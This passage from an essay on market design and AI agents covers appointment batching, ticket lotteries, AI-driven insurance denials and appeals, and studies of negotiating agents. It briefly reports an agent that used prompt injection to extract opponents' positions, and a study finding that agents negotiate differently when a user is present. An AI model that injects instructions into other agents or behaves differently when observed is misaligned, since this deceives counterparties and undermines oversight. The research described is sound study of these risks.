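| Batch | 5 | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| Batch | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

(The payoffs for five seekers include an adjustment for the fact that one of them always has to go without.)

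Resellers made money only when slots were given out first come, first served and there were more seekers than slots. Even then they made less than the 70 points theory predicted, partly because seekers refused to pay them in about a quarter of the cases where paying would have left the seeker better off. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that some seekers wanted to punish the resellers for blocking the slots.

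Every group played the versions in the same order, so learning could have affected the comparison. But resellers came back when first come, first served was used again and left when the batch system returned, which learning alone wouldn't explain. The experiment is good evidence that people understand the change in incentives, but it can't show how well a public office would run the system or what tactics a professional reseller would come up with after six months.

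A French research institute, IPP (2021), suggested using batches for the appointments that foreigners need at prefectures, where resellers had undermined equal access. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) proposes that people register first and that the office then invite small groups in turn to book, using a lottery to order people with equal priority. Invited people choose from the remaining slots, so being fast only gets them ahead of others in their group. According to an account from Singapore cited in the paper, separating registration from booking prevented surges on the website.

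Financial markets have a similar race. An exchange that handles orders one at a time rewards whoever reacts first, and trading firms have spent heavily on faster data connections. In a 2015 paper that Hakimov and colleagues compare with their own work, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together. Being slightly faster then rarely matters, so traders compete on price. An exchange can let the highest bidder win within each batch, but a consulate that wants to treat rich and poor applicants alike needs another method, such as a lottery.

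### Why names still matter

A lottery removes the reward for being fast but rewards entering many times. Suppose 20,000 people each enter a draw for 1,000 tickets once, and a reseller enters another 20,000 times. The reseller can expect to win 500 tickets, worth £12,500 at £25 each. A lottery therefore needs a way to limit each person to one entry, which may mean some kind of personhood check.

For appointments, much of the solution already exists. A consulate checks the visitor's passport anyway, so nobody can use a slot booked under an invented name. Invented entries can still do damage by becoming no-shows. In the Berlin experiment, resellers who entered the batch market submitted ten or more requests about 40 per cent of the time.

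*Black market for appointments* (American Economic Association, 2021) says that allocating tickets in batches is unlikely to work for major concerts and sports events, where checking everyone's identity is too burdensome. FIFA used a lottery for oversubscribed matches at the 2018 World Cup, and people still resold tickets. Organisers often announce identity checks and then don't carry them out, perhaps because they want a full stadium.

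Hakimov and colleagues suggest checking a few people at random and turning away anyone whose identity doesn't match the ticket. To estimate roughly how many checks that might take, suppose a fan would pay £90 for a seat with a face value of £60. If the organiser checks one person in ten, the fan should still pay up to £81 for a resold ticket, which leaves the reseller a profit of up to £21. The profit disappears only when the organiser checks one person in three. Fewer checks would be enough if fans strongly dislike the risk of travelling to a concert and not getting in.

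Making tickets non-transferable also hurts fans who fall ill or have to work. The organiser can buy their tickets back at face value and put them in the next draw, much as the batch system does with cancelled appointments. That draw then needs to be early enough for the winners to make plans.

### What a lottery loses

A lottery gives devoted fans and people with only a mild interest the same chance of a ticket. Suppose 5,000 keen fans would each gain £40 from a £60 ticket, and 15,000 people with a mild interest would each gain £5. There are 1,000 tickets, and nobody can resell them. Queuing takes time that each person values at £6, while using an agent is free.

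| Rule | Who takes part | A keen fan's chance | Total gain to fans | Seller's extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue without agents | 5,000 keen | 20% | £10,000 | £0 |
| Queue where agents wait | All 20,000 | 5% | £13,750 | £0 |
| Free lottery | All 20,000 | 5% | £13,750 | £0 |
| Auction | 5,000 keen | 20% | £0 | £40,000 |

When people have to queue themselves, those with only a mild interest stay at home, and every ticket goes to a keen fan. But the 5,000 people in the queue use up £30,000 worth of time to share £40,000 in gains. The lottery wastes no time, but three-quarters of the tickets go to mildly interested people. With these numbers, the lottery is slightly better than the queue, but it could be worse if the mildly interested group were larger or less interested.

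The queue's one advantage over the lottery is that it shows who is keen enough to wait, and agents take that away. If people can send agents to wait for them, all 20,000 will join, and the queue will give tickets to the same mix of people as the lottery does. In practice the queue would probably do worse, because people would pay for agents that arrive a little earlier. Switching to a lottery therefore loses less information about keenness than it seems to, since agents have already removed much of it from the queue.

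The Berlin experiment also found a small loss of this kind. When there were five seekers and all four slots were filled, the people who got them had an average rank of 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 in the batch system. Rank 1 is the seeker who valued a slot most. Resellers sort people by willingness to pay, but keep much of the benefit themselves.

If tickets won by lottery could be resold, mildly interested winners would sell them to keen fans, and both could gain. But resale would also make every lottery entry worth money, which would attract resellers.

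People may also lose a lottery repeatedly, so Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving more tickets in the draw to those who have waited longer or have an urgent need. A plain waiting list would also stop resellers, but people join waiting lists long before they need anything. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat had reached 20 years, parents put newborn babies on the list.

### Why ticket auctions didn't catch on

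An auction removes the reseller's margin by letting the price rise to what people will pay. In one common form, the highest bidders win and each pays the amount of the highest losing bid. In the table above, that price would be £100, and a draw among the keen fans would settle the tie.

Ticketmaster introduced auctions for some concert tickets in 2003. Budish and Bhave (2023), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, compared the auction prices with the tickets' resale value on eBay and found that the auctions roughly doubled performers' revenue. According to an earlier draft, reported in Chicago Booth's *Why performers should have ticket auctions*, someone who resold on eBay would have made an average of $135.85 per ticket after buying at face value, but only $6.07 after buying at the auction price. Auctions therefore leave resellers with hardly any reason to spend money on buying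 tickets faster.

Even so, the auctions failed to catch on, according to NBER's *Performance Ticket Auctions* (2017). Fans have little reason to miss them, since the auction in the table gives the seller £40,000 and the fans nothing, though it spares them the queue. Budish himself thinks consumers are unlikely to feel the benefits, and he suggests that preventing resale could reward loyal fans, according to the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023). A performer who deliberately sells cheap tickets to fans on ordinary incomes could not do so in an auction.

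Auctions suit public offices even less well, because governments usually don't want access to services such as driving tests and visa interviews to depend on income. Some governments do sell faster service at a fixed price, as China does for visas.

Restaurants may differ on whether they want to stop resellers. When resellers book tables under invented names and sell them on, the restaurant often gets none of the money and risks an empty table. Hakimov and colleagues point out that processing bookings in batches and checking identity at the door would stop this, but that some restaurants may be happy to fill their tables with the people willing to pay most. Those restaurants could sell the best tables themselves. A neighbourhood restaurant that wants its regulars back could hold some tables for them and offer the rest in a daily draw, although a diner who wants to eat out tonight may not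 wait for the result.

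## Complaints, refunds and insurance appeals

Unlike a ticket seller, who earns the same whichever fan gets the seat, a company that owes its customers money keeps whatever they don't claim. It can therefore profit from a slow complaints process even if nobody designed it to be slow.

Suppose a company owes 1,000 customers $50 each and refuses every first request. Getting the money after that takes two hours of filling in forms and waiting on hold, and only 100 customers persist. The company pays them a total of $5,000 and spends $20 of staff time on each, so it spends $7,000 instead of the $50,000 it would have spent by paying everyone on the first request.

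Waiting on hold for two hours is about as burdensome for an honest customer as for a dishonest one, so persistence is a poor signal of who has a valid claim. Long hold times, like ten-page application forms, mostly favour people with time to spare.

If every customer has an applicant agent that keeps pursuing the refund at no cost to them, all 1,000 eventually get the money they are owed. A company that still refuses first requests spends $50,000 on refunds and $20,000 on staff, so it would do better to pay immediately. The escalation stops because refusing no longer saves the company money.

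But customers' agents will end the stalling only if stalling stays expensive for the company, and the company can automate too. If a gatekeeper agent handles each repeated request for 10 cents, refusing all 1,000 customers once costs $100. That still saves the company money if more than two of them give up, perhaps because they have no agent or miss a deadline.

### What the agents do in a complaint

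A customer's agent can find the order number and the company's terms, draft the complaint and send it before the deadline. It can also phone the company, work through the menu and wait on hold. If the company refuses, the agent can appeal or complain to a regulator. Cancelling a subscription involves similar work, such as clicking through several offers to stay. Most people could do all of this themselves, so the main benefit of an agent is that it keeps going through tedious steps.

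On the company's side, a chatbot usually answers first. It looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and then grants the request, refuses it or passes it to a person. Companies can limit what the bot may grant without human approval, for instance to $50. Claimants then have a reason to look for this fixed limit. If their agents learn that the bot pays any claim under $50 without requiring evidence, the company can expect many claims just below that amount.

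Fraud scoring makes that harder, because the company can treat a request differently if the account is new or has a long history of refunds. It can also penalise honest people who use agents. Someone whose agent claims for every late parcel may have the same refund record as a fraudster, even though every claim was valid. (Experiments on agents that bargain over such offers belong to the next section.)

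### Invented damage

Someone who wanted a refund for an intact mug used to have to break it or find a convincing picture of a broken one. Now an image generator can add a crack to a photo of the mug on the customer's table. A photo used to be evidence of real damage because faking one took effort, but producing one now takes almost no effort whether or not the mug is broken.

Suppose 500 people with false claims join the 1,000 customers who are owed $50 each. Paying everybody costs $75,000, of which $25,000 goes to false claims. If a perfectly accurate check costs $10 per claim, checking all 1,500 costs $15,000 and saves that $25,000. At these prices, the check saves more than it costs if more than one claim in five is false. If fake pictures get half of the false claims through, the check saves only $12,500, which is less than it costs.

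The company could then ask customers to send the mug back. This again separates honest claimants from dishonest ones, since someone with an intact mug has to give it up. Honest customers still have to find a box and go to the post office, and some won't bother. Even so, requiring a return is better than a long wait on hold, because it burdens false claimants more than honest ones.

### Rules for chatbots and cancellations

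A company may have to honour what its chatbot promises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

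The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its logic is sound, since customers can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. It could also have the unwelcome effect of encouraging companies to use chatbots that can refuse requests or send people elsewhere but can't grant anything, because those are the safest for the company.

DoNotPay sold an applicant agent that offered help with parking tickets, refunds and cancellations, and advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In early 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. The order does not stop people from using software to pursue refunds.

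The FTC also tried to reduce friction directly with its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives. An older federal law still requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, but it leaves more room to argue about what "simple" means.

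A right to reach a human helps people whose problem doesn't fit the chatbot's categories. The European limits on automated decisions, which also apply to hiring, include such a right, though a disputed $50 refund may not be significant enough to qualify. If every customer's agent asks for a person first, the people who need one wait longer, as happens when requests surge at a government office.

### How American health insurers use AI

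The contest is most serious in US health insurance. Insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. They also review claims after treatment and may refuse to pay.

Regulators surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states and found that 84 per cent used AI or machine learning for some purpose, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, 37 per cent used AI for prior authorisation and 44 per cent for deciding claims. Fewer than a quarter told doctors and hospitals when they had used it.

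Software usually compares a request with the insurer's coverage rules and the patient's records. It approves the clear cases and sends the rest to a clinician, sometimes with a summary of the file. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna all maintain that AI doesn't deny care. Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles hospitals' billing, told TechTarget that this is technically true but that software determines which requests risk a denial. Her employer is on the hospitals' side in these disputes, but her point is still valid.

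Suppose doctors make 1,000 requests and 900 deserve approval. If the software approves 800 of the 900 and sends the remaining 200 requests to a reviewer, half of the reviewer's cases deserve approval, compared with nine in ten before. A reviewer who comes to expect bad requests may be too quick to refuse the 100 good ones. Mello and colleagues also worry that an AI summary can suggest the "right" answer before the reviewer has looked at the evidence. They want clinicians to assess complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny.

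Human review can also be a formality. In a lawsuit against Cigna, patients allege that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system flagged treatments that didn't match preset criteria, a task that doesn't require modern AI. Cigna called the news report behind the allegation "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

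Executives at nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts that using AI in coverage decisions would help them save money, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*. The savings could come from faster approvals as well as more denials. Mello and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well these tools work, and warn that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions may treat wrongful denials as correct.

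In January 2026 the US government also began a pilot called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. By the end of March, one contractor in Washington state had approved 47 per cent of the requests it had decided, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, which summarises a report by a group campaigning to end the pilot. The government chose treatments it considered vulnerable to fraud or abuse, so a low approval rate doesn't by itself show that the contractor wrongly refused requests.

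### How many people appeal

The best data come from two parts of American health insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that insure more than half of people in Medicare. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans people buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov.

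| | Medicare Advantage: requests before treatment | HealthCare.gov plans: in-network claims after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 52.8 million | 451 million |
| Share denied | 7.7% | 19% |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals that changed the decision | 80.7% | About 34% |

In Medicare Advantage, about 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials were fully or partly overturned on appeal, while patients and doctors did not appeal 3.6 million. If a third of those appeals would also have succeeded, insurers refused another 1.2 million requests that would have been at least partly granted on appeal. The true share is unknown, because patients and doctors presumably appeal the strongest cases first.

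KFF points out that a successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer was wrong, because the first request may have lacked the necessary documents. But Centene, which denied 12.3 per cent of requests, changed its decision in 95.5 per cent of appeals. When an insurer reverses its decisions on appeal that often, its first refusal does little except show whether anyone will object or send more paperwork, and in either case the patient waits for treatment.

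The HealthCare.gov figures should be read with more caution. Some of the 85 million denied claims were paid later under a new claim, so fewer than 85 million patients lost money. Only 5 per cent of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 25 per cent were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and 36 per cent were listed as "other". For many denials, an agent that corrected the form would be more useful than one that argued the appeal in a letter.

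Surveys suggest that people appeal more often when the refusal matters to them. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) describes a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance. About a fifth said that they or a relative had received a denial in the past year, and around half of those appealed. People probably forget a rejected duplicate claim and remember a refused scan, and they may count an angry phone call as an appeal.

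Many people don't know how they can challenge an insurance denial. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 per cent thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. An applicant agent could help a great deal just by telling people about these options.

### Software that writes appeals

*AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) reports that businesses and non-profits now offer patients AI tools for getting claims paid and understanding medical bills. One such company, Claimable, charges $50 per case and covers 28 conditions. It draws on a fixed collection of medical studies, insurance law and earlier appeals to reduce the risk of invented citations. The company says about three in four users get their denial reversed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

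The company reported that figure itself, without a comparison group. Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors already win four in five appeals, many presumably without such a tool. Claimable also chooses which conditions to cover, and people with hopeless cases are less likely to pay. Even so, for a treatment worth $2,000 to the patient, the fee is worth paying if the tool raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points.

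Counterforce Health, a rival, is free. It spends a few cents on each letter and $1.50 for every ten minutes that Maxwell, its voice assistant, runs, according to CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. At that rate, an hour on hold costs $9. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients* described a Counterforce voice product, then in development, that would phone insurers for patients.

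Appeals are getting longer as well as cheaper. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes an eleven-page appeal that a Californian patient sent to UnitedHealth's chief executive in September 2026 with Claimable's help. The appeal asks the insurer to cover an out-of-network specialist surgeon. It cites the 72-hour deadline for urgent decisions, demands a named and suitably qualified reviewer, and asks for the complete file. The patient also sent it to the head of the company whose health plan would pay for the operation. Few patients could have written such an appeal alone, and an insurer can't easily dismiss it with a standard letter.

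Doctors use AI for appeals too. GZERO Media's *Your new insurance advocate is AI* cites a medical association's survey which found that doctors and their staff spend an average of 12 hours a week dealing with denials. One physician tells the software to make his letters four times as long. If that works, others will copy him, and insurers will have another reason to use software to read the letters.

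### Lawsuits and state laws

Courts have let several lawsuits over automated denials go ahead, but patients often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. In the Cigna case, the company produced a statement that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through its PxDx system, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) therefore barred those three from challenging the use of PxDx, though they could still dispute the denials.

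By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides were still gathering evidence three years after the case began.

Patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool its subsidiary used for patients in nursing facilities. They argue that the insurer broke its contract because its documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not its source code or data. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found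 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the subsidiary and its tool. The timing suggests that the tool may have increased denials, but other changes at the company could also have contributed.

The patients want to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) they propose to measure part of the damages by how much customers overpaid for their insurance. If a court accepts that measure, the insurer could owe money even to people who never appealed. This would reduce the insurer's savings from friction more directly than any number of individual appeals. As of August 2026, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

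State legislatures have written rules for insurers' screening agents. KFF found that Illinois allows only a qualified clinician to deny a treatment as medically unnecessary. Alabama requires insurers' AI to consider the patient's history, Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, and Texas lets its regulator inspect the systems. Medicare Advantage plans face similar federal rules on human review and individual circumstances.

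These protections have large gaps. Most of the state laws apply to judgments about medical need, which are a small share of the reasons for denials on HealthCare.gov. The laws probably can't regulate health plans that private employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome. Requiring a doctor to review every denial achieves little if the rule allows a review of 1.2 seconds.

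### When more appeals are worth their cost

If agents raised the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appeal from 11.5 to 50 per cent, and weaker cases lowered the success rate to 60 per cent, insurers would overturn about 1.2 million denials a year instead of 380,000. If each appeal cost the two sides a combined $100 to write and review, the extra appeals would cost about $160 million, or $190 for each additional success. That seems cheap when the alternative is going without a hospital stay or a course of chemotherapy. If only 5 per cent of the extra appeals succeeded, each additional success would cost $2,000, and most of the effort would be wasted.

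Success rates are an imperfect guide to whether appeals have merit, though. An insurer overwhelmed by eleven-page letters might approve some unnecessary treatments because that costs less than reviewing the appeals. Other customers would then pay for those treatments through higher premiums.

Escalation is harder to justify when hospitals and insurers fight over the size of a bill. Hospitals use AI to document treatment with billing codes that bring in more money, and insurers use it to challenge those codes. Blue Cross Blue Shield's analysis of its own claims suggests that more aggressive, AI-assisted coding may account for about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide, according to The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* (2026). Insurers have an interest in a high estimate, and some of the new codes may describe treatment that hospitals used to underbill.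 But much of this contest only moves money between hospitals and insurers, and both must pay for the software. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that each side can profit from the escalation even as the system's total costs rise.

Financial penalties for wrongful refusals would help. In the example at the start, a company with a 10-cent gatekeeper agent profits from stalling if three of its 1,000 customers give up. If it had to add $5 to every refund it had wrongly refused at first, at least 93 would have to give up for stalling to be profitable. Someone would have to decide which refusals were wrongful, and a flat penalty could also push companies into paying doubtful claims.

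Insurers can also require fewer requests. UnitedHealth has cut the number of services that need prior authorisation and started a "gold card" programme, which exempts some doctors and hospitals from it. Medicare has a similar exemption for equipment suppliers if, for example, it has approved at least 90 per cent of their requests. Neither side then needs an agent for routine cases. But these exemptions depend on a track record, so a newly opened practice still has to request authorisation for every service that requires it.

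## Negotiation between consumer agents and company agents

Some claims have no single right answer, so the customer's agent and the company's agent have to bargain. Suppose Dana's broadband was down for ten days and she wants a credit on her bill. She would accept $40, but would rather complain to the regulator than take less. The company's agent can give up to $80 without asking a person. Neither side knows the other's limit.

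Economists call a private limit like this a reservation price, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines as the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. Any credit between $40 and $80 is better for both sides than no deal, so the agents have $40 to divide.

### What cheap time changes

In the standard model of bargaining, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and delay makes an agreement worth less to each of them. A side's patience is the share of the value that remains after one round of waiting. If both sides know the range and each other's patience, the first offer is just good enough that the other side doesn't gain by waiting to make its own. The side that goes first gets a share of

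(1 − q)/(1 − p·q),

where p is its own patience and q is the other side's. If Dana's side makes the first offer, this gives:

| Dana's patience | Company's patience | Dana's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $61 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | $51 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | $46 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | $77.50 |

Someone waiting on hold after work is in the position shown in the third row. An agent can wait all night at almost no cost, so using one moves Dana up to the first row.

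*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested the same four combinations of patience with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, which negotiated supply contracts with each other. The patience written into the prompts accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. Liang and Xu point out that the patience in the prompt doesn't have to match what delay really costs the user, so anyone can choose a patient agent for free. The company can do the same. Talks took longest when both sides were patient, at 3.4 rounds on average. Each agent also knew the other's patience, whereas Dana's agent would have to guess the company's, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

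Because an agent costs little to run, it can also negotiate with many companies at once. While Dana's agent argues about the credit, it can ask three rival providers what they would offer her to switch. A good offer gives her a reason to hold out for more than $40.

The company has a different advantage because it negotiates the same kind of claim thousands of times, while Dana has only one outage to learn from. If most customers' agents run on a handful of models, the company can try different opening offers on each and keep the ones that lead to the smallest credits. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a similar process, in which service agents are trained on conversations with simulated customers to balance usefulness against cost, under set compensation rules and limits on the agents' authority.

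### How private limits leak

If the company's agent learns that Dana would accept $40, it has little reason to offer $60. *MAGPIE* (2025) measured how much private information agents reveal in negotiations. When nobody had told GPT-4 which facts were sensitive, it fully disclosed 11 per cent of them and partly disclosed or hinted at another 49 per cent.

Instructions don't always stop a buyer's agent from revealing its budget. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested nine models in negotiations over real cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Buyers had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Some sellers then raised the price above the normal retail price to match the budget, and the buyers accepted.

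A generous budget can lead a buyer to pay more even if the seller never learns of it. Agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer with a tight budget can complete a purchase only at a big discount. Still, Dana would probably do better to give her agent a target of $80 than to tell it she would settle for $40.

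An agent's offers can also reveal its unstated limit. If Dana's agent asks for $120, then $80, $60 and $50, each concession is half the previous one, so the offers are approaching $40. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) shows that encryption can't prevent this, since the information is in the pattern and timing of the offers. It proposes adding randomness to the agent's behaviour, which made an observer's guesses 43 to 50 per cent less accurate.

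Negotiating agents can also trick each other. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The entry that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, meaning text that the other agent mistakes for instructions, to make its opponents reveal their positions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, so this trick may not work on newer models.

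Dana's agent has to disclose some information, because the company needs her account number and the dates of the outage. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains agents to protect their users' interests, therefore scores them jointly on whether they got what the task required and whether they preserved the user's bargaining position.

### Whether a stronger agent gets a better deal

Zhu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, one of their best negotiators, with three weaker models. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more than buyers with a strong one, and sellers with a weak agent received 7 to 14 per cent less. Zhu and colleagues describe the second figure as a loss of profit, but they calculated it from the price, so the loss of profit would be larger. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes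 dominate the result.

The clearest evidence from real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they wanted to buy. Each person's agent then got $100 to spend and negotiated in a Slack channel without human involvement. The researchers ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

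For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial because the median item cost $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic benefits if people believe a better model pays for itself, and its employees are an unusual sample, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing.

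Liang and Xu found a smaller gap within OpenAI's models. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Across companies, general capability predicted bargaining results poorly. Against other companies' best models, Qwen3-Max kept 27 per cent of the gains when it was selling, while Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 per cent. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers got 70 per cent with Qwen models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. Dana couldn't learn how well a model bargains from an ordinary ranking of chatbots, and the pattern might change with the next version.

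The evidence is mixed on whether users' instructions affect how well their agents bargain. Some people in Project Deal told their agents to bargain aggressively, which made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices. In Vaccaro's competition, agents with more dominant instructions got better terms when they reached a deal, while those with warmer instructions reached more deals but on worse terms. The results may differ because Vaccaro's competitors refined their instructions over several rounds, while the Anthropic staff in Project Deal gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes varied more when people wrote prompts for agents than when they bargained themselves. Delegating to an agent therefore doesn't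 necessarily cancel out differences in people's bargaining skill.

### Deals that are worse for both sides

A weak agent can also reduce the total value that the two sides can divide. Suppose the broadband company could give Dana a faster connection for three months, which would cost it $10 and be worth $30 to her. If the agents bargain only over cash and settle on a $60 credit, they miss a deal that is better for both sides. A $45 credit plus the faster connection would be worth $75 to Dana and cost the company $55.

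Liang and Xu's contracts set both a quantity and a payment, so a badly chosen quantity wasted value whatever the payment. The companies' best models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible gains, their middle models 96.4 per cent and their weakest models 91.0 per cent. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle models and none for the best. Such a mistake usually benefits the other side, so the other agent has no reason to point it out.

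An agent can claim a large share without destroying value. The overall winner of Vaccaro's competition told its agent to analyse its goals, limits and opponent before negotiating. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of negotiations, and ranked in the top 1 per cent for creating value and the top 7 per cent for claiming it. The agent that used prompt injection left its opponents among the least satisfied, which would be bad for a company that wants to keep its customers.

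Agents may also fail to stop negotiating. Zhu and colleagues found that some weaker buyer agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its final offer, until they reached the 30-round limit.

An agent can do worse for its customer when it has more companies to choose from. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents searched for restaurants and building contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid. With perfect search results, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

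One probable reason is that agents tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never the third. In such a market, a business gains more by replying a second earlier than by cutting its price. If Dana's agent behaves like this when she looks for a new broadband provider, providers start to compete on how quickly they reply to it.

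### Whether users notice a worse deal

Users don't seem to notice a disadvantage as large as the one Project Deal found. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, people rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

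This isn't surprising, since people don't see the deal they could have had. If Dana gets $46, she knows it's more than her minimum, but not that the company would have paid $80. A finished task can hide a poor result in the same way. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on arranging meetings and buying products for a user. The models completed nearly all the tasks but often got the user a much worse result than they could have. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) likewise concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its user faithfully.

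Watching the agent negotiate may not be a reliable check either. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence changes how an agent negotiates.

### Agents that the other side supplies or shuts out

The broadband company might offer Dana an agent in its own app, but it would have a conflict of interest because it has to pay the credit. A marketplace that supplies agents to both buyers and sellers has a milder conflict. If it earns a fee on each completed sale, it gains more from quick agreement than from hard bargaining.

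An independent provider can have this problem too. If it charges a flat subscription and pays for the computing, every extra round of bargaining costs it money. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh decision quality against saved effort. Users can easily see the effort saved, but if they can't judge the quality of the deal, providers will probably compete on convenience.

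Companies may prefer not to deal with outside agents at all, and they have some good reasons. An impostor could claim a customer's credit, and a badly built agent could send a hundred messages a minute. But a company would also save money by turning away the agents that bargain best. Courts have only begun to consider how far a company may legally go in blocking agents, for example in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over a shopping agent.

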